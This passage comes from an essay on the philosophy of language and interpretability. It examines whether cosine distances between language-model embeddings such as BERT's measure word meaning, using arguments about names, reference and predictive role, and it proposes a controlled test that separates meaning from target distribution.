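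*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the defence altogether. It observes that conceptual role theory is most natural for logical words such as "and", which don't refer to anything in the world, but maintains that even "and" is meaningless when a language model produces it. Zimmerman and colleagues are more optimistic. They reason that because language models receive only sequences of symbols, whatever they know must have come from patterns in those sequences. They conclude that such patterns are enough for reasonably human-like performance, particularly in relating words to one another. Their claim is about what models can do with language, so it could be true even if cosine were a bad measure of meaning.

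### Names and their bearers

Names are the hardest case for the view that a word's meaning is just its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on names describes a theory, going back to John Stuart Mill, that a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence. If that is right, "Emily" and "Michael" differ in meaning whenever they refer to different people, even if they can replace a masked word in exactly the same sentences.

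Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that what a name refers to depends on the history of its use. Someone introduces a name for a person or thing, and others pick it up. So, as *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains, examining only the speaker of "John is in Paris" won't reveal what "Paris" refers to.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) illustrates this with Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, although his one substantive belief fits only Gödel. Another example in the paper, which comes from Hilary Putnam, is closer to "Emily" and "Michael". Many people know nothing that distinguishes an elm from a beech. If one of them points at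 an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is still false, because the two words refer to different trees even though they have the same role in that person's thinking.

Mandelkern and Linzen use these cases to defend language models. The words in the training text have histories that connect them to people and things, so a model's words may refer too, if the model counts as part of the linguistic community, a question they leave open. But if a word's history determines what it refers to, distance can't measure reference. In another of Putnam's cases, Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. A model trained there, before anyone knew the chemistry, could have exactly the same weights as one trained here. All the distances between its vectors would then be the same, but its word "water" would refer to a different liquid.

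Piantadosi and Hill hold that the right relations between concepts allow one to determine what a word refers to. This is plausible for a grounded name, since being a senator, a secretary of state and a presidential candidate together narrows "Hillary" down to one person. But it can't be a general rule, because Luke's beliefs about Peano lead to the wrong man. A generic name outside any text gives even less information about whom it refers to.

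A defender of use can also appeal to the name's role within a particular text. In a report of a trial where the jury convicted Emily and Michael testified, the two names have different roles. Context states can capture this difference, but token vectors can't, because every occurrence of "Emily" has the same one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers face a similar choice about whether to treat "Alice" as many names that are spelled alike, each with its own bearer, or as a single name whose bearer varies. A token vector could correspond at most to the single name.

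For someone who thinks meaning includes both use and reference, close vectors for two names can be partial evidence about their meaning. Someone who thinks meaning is only use must either call two perfectly interchangeable names synonyms or find some difference in use that corresponds to the difference between the things they name.

### What cosine leaves undetermined

Cosine similarity can mislead even as a measure of predictive role. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied recommender systems that give each user and each item, such as a film, a vector and predict a user's choices from dot products. One common training objective, like the softmax, does not fix the scale of each dimension. Stretching a dimension in one set of vectors and shrinking it by the same factor in the other changes the cosines but not the predictions.

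When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permissible scaling gives any two different items a cosine of exactly 0, so every item is similar only to itself. Other scalings give quite different similarities with the same predictions. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups. With vectors of 50 numbers, three reasonable scalings of one trained model produced very different patterns of cosines. A second objective, which penalises the size of each set of vectors separately, gave a unique set of cosines, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best guide to similarity.

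Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems. BERT has this problem in the vector that people usually extract, which is the output of its last encoder layer. That layer ends by normalising the vector, then multiplying each of its 768 numbers by a learned factor and adding a learned constant. If the factor and constant for one number are doubled, and every weight that later steps apply to that number is halved, all of BERT's predictions stay the same but the cosines between its last-layer vectors change. Training settles on one of these versions, although the others predict hidden words equally well.

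*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues in reply that the problem comes from combining cosine with the wrong training objective. If training scales every vector to length 1 before computing the loss, it can't freely stretch individual dimensions, because the stretched vectors would generally no longer have length 1. Contrastive sentence models are usually trained this way. Scaling the vectors only after training doesn't fix the problem, because the dimensions already have arbitrary relative sizes.

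This is a good defence of cosine as a well-defined quantity for such models, but it doesn't establish Bouhsine's further claim that the cosines of sentence models reflect genuine semantic relationships. Training for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 used cosines, yet names still usually outweighed the plot in Manchanda and Shivaswamy's tests.

Word frequency also affects cosine. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT's vectors for pairs of uses in which a word had the same meaning. Each doubling of the word's frequency went with a cosine about 0.01 lower, after controlling for the word's number of senses, whether its two forms were identical, and whether it was a noun. A word a thousand times as common would therefore have a cosine about 0.1 lower between two uses with the same meaning. Frequency and these controls together explained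 only 24% of the variation, but anyone comparing rare names with common verbs could easily mistake a frequency difference for a difference in meaning.

### Information that barely affects distance

A model can also compute something reliably even when it accounts for little of the variation among the model's vectors. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input. The first answer depended on the input linearly, and the second in a more complicated way. The network got both right on every new example. Yet in the layer just before the output, the first answer accounted for over 50% of the variation among the vectors and the second for only about 5%.

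If yes and no are equally common for each question and the two features contribute to the states independently, a difference in the easy feature adds about ten times as much to the squared distance between two states as a difference in the hard one. Someone looking only at distances would conclude that the network barely registers the hard feature, even though its answers depend completely on that feature.

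Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. A network trained on both the easy and the hard question looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another experiment, networks trained on the same hard questions resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy ones. Using cosine instead of other measures didn't remove the bias.

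Lampinen and colleagues trace the bias partly to the order of learning, since networks usually learn simple features first and those features take up more space. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between hard and simple features. Another cause is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads the information over more dimensions. How often a feature occurs in the data also affects the bias. The biases appear in transformers too.

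A masked model probably learns what kind of word fits a gap more easily than it learns who did what to whom. Distances between embeddings could therefore mostly reflect the kind of word, even if the model also tracked the events and used them well. The experiments don't test this, but they show why a small distance is weak evidence that a model ignores a difference in meaning.

### A test that separates the explanations

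A better test would vary meaning and predictive role independently. The table gives one pair of gaps for each combination, with "Emily" as the hidden name.

| | Same target distribution, or nearly | Different target distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "___ was convicted of fraud" and "___ was found guilty of fraud" | "The court convicted ___ of fraud" and "The ___ convicted Emily of fraud" |
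| Different meaning | "___ was convicted of fraud" and "___ won the medicine prize" | "___ won the medicine prize" and "The ___ convicted Emily of fraud" |

People would rate the complete sentences, while the model would process the versions with gaps. A real study would need hundreds of pairs of each type, matched for length, word frequency and the number of words the two sentences share.

The following average distances are invented. They are 1 minus the cosine, for two imaginary models called P and Q.

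| Pairs of gaps | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, same targets | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Different meaning, same targets | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Same meaning, different targets | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Different meaning, different targets | 0.62 | 0.65 |

In model P, a difference in meaning adds 0.02 to the distance and a difference in targets adds 0.50. In model Q, the figures are 0.20 and 0.35. The distances in P therefore depend almost entirely on predictive role, while those in Q also depend substantially on meaning.

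A study that didn't vary meaning and target separately could easily miss this, because in ordinary text, sentences with different meanings usually have different targets too. Suppose that in a sample of 100 pairs, 40 match in both meaning and target, 40 differ in both, 10 match only in meaning, and 10 match only in target. In model P, the average distance is then 0.20 for pairs with the same meaning and 0.52 for pairs with different meanings. In model Q, the averages are 0.17 and 0.58. Distance appears to track meaning well in both models, although the effect of meaning is ten times as large in Q.

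Real differences in meaning and targets are matters of degree, so the general form of the test is a regression:

$$D=a+b\,T+c\,M+\text{error}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two states, $T$ the divergence between their target distributions and $M$ the difference in meaning according to human raters. The question is whether $c$ is clearly above zero, that is, whether the ratings still help to predict distance once $T$ is in the equation. The partial correlation expresses the same idea:

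$$r_{DM\cdot T}=\frac{r_{DM}-r_{DT}\,r_{MT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{DT}^2)(1-r_{MT}^2)}}$$

In another invented example, distance correlates at 0.60 with the ratings and at 0.80 with target divergence. If the ratings and the divergence correlate at 0.75, the partial correlation between distance and the ratings, controlling for divergence, is exactly 0. The ratings then add nothing, although a correlation of 0.60 would look like good evidence on its own. If the ratings and the divergence correlate at only 0.50, the partial correlation is 0.38.

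Errors in measuring the target distributions would bias the test in favour of meaning. In the example with a partial correlation of 0, suppose the researcher's estimate of the divergence has random errors and correlates at 0.9 with the true value. The partial correlation would then rise to 0.22, only because the estimate doesn't remove all of the effect of predictive role. Such errors are likely because standard measures of divergence give almost no weight to rare names that can still affect the vectors. Researchers could estimate the distributions in several ways, such as from people's guesses and from other models, and check that the result holds for each.

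The result also depends on which layer and position researchers measure. The vector that BERT multiplies with the output vectors is unsuitable because, under mild conditions, BERT's predictions already determine it, so a complete control for those predictions would leave nothing for meaning to explain. The encoder's last vector and the layers below it can hold information that the predictions don't determine. At a visible "Emily", the most likely target in both sentences is "Emily" itself, while an average over the whole text includes the states at "fraud" and "prize", so differences in wording alone could separate the texts. Researchers should therefore report each layer and position separately.

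Brain research offers a precedent for controlling for prediction before interpreting similarity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compare language models' states with brain scans of people reading or listening. In one, Merlin and Toneva controlled for next-word prediction accuracy and information about single words, and still found a similarity between the models and the brain's language regions. In another, Lin and colleagues used untrained networks of matching size as a baseline, and the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. An untrained BERT would also be a useful baseline for the crossed test, since two sentences that share words may get similar vectors before any training.

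### A small-scale version of the test

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on artificial data in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Their transformer learned to predict sequences in which two random bits precede a third bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally unpredictable whether the first is 0 or 1, but the two cases still differ because the first bit helps determine the third. An ideal predictor has to distinguish 36 such states of knowledge, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next bit.

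The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's states to these states of knowledge and measured the distances between the mapped states. Distances between the true states of knowledge accounted for 95% of the variation in the measured distances, while differences in the next-bit predictions accounted for only 31%. So the transformer kept distinctions that weren't needed for the next prediction. The comparison somewhat favours the states of knowledge, because the researchers chose the map to fit them. Distances between the transformer's raw states might show a different pattern.

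The distinctions became clear only when Shai and colleagues combined the states from all the layers. They could not be recovered from any single layer, including the last, so an embedding taken from one layer would have missed them.

The same reasoning applies to language. "Emily was convicted of fraud" and "Emily won the medicine prize" may lead to similar guesses about the name but different guesses about whether a later sentence mentions prison or a ceremony. Encoding the difference somewhere therefore helps a model predict. This also complicates the crossed test. If the ratings still predict distance after controlling for the targets at one gap, predictive role at other gaps may explain why. Someone who thinks that meaning is use can accept this and say that meaning is predictive role across all gaps. A critic who thinks that a name means its bearer will point out that swapping "Emily"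 and "Michael" throughout a text changes whom it is about but leaves most of those predictions almost unchanged.

### Changing a vector and watching the output

A correlation between distance and meaning, even a carefully controlled one, doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers can test this by changing a vector and seeing what happens to the output, as Ferry and colleagues did when they swapped one object for another inside a model of token boards. For the fraud and prize sentences, one could take the part of a lower layer's state that seems to encode the event in one text and copy it into the other. If the model then filled a later gap with "honoured" instead of "sentenced", that would be good evidence that it uses this part of the state to represent what happened. Changing the last layer's state at the masked name wouldn't test this, because that state affects only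 the guess at the name.

Lampinen and colleagues warn that such experiments can confirm one mechanism without showing whether others exist. Researchers usually choose which part of a state to change by looking for strong signals, so they may never test a weak but important one. A strong change can also mask other mechanisms that normally contribute. In the extreme case, a system can compute with information that no simple analysis could find. Homomorphic encryption, for example, allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, and the encrypted numbers reveal nothing obvious about their content at any step.

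Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend studying behaviour as completely as possible alongside the representations. Behavioural tests should also cover varied tasks, since a model that succeeds on one may fail on another. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on the planets, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. Testing whether a model understands the fraud sentence should likewise involve more than having it fill the gap. Researchers could ask it who might appeal and what the court decided, then change the names and the wording and check that the answers change only where they should.

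The opposite mistake is to conclude that information is missing because a model fails to separate two situations well in one test. In the Othello experiments, the transformer that tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves had still learned a good deal about the boards themselves. After further training, it identified which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had never learned to predict moves.

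If BERT gave the gaps in the fraud and prize sentences nearly the same vector, that would be an expected result of training it to guess names. It would not show that BERT can't tell a crime from an honour, let alone that newer and larger models can't. A better way to judge whether a current system understands the difference, however one defines understanding, is to look at how it answers questions, draws inferences and acts on the two sentences.
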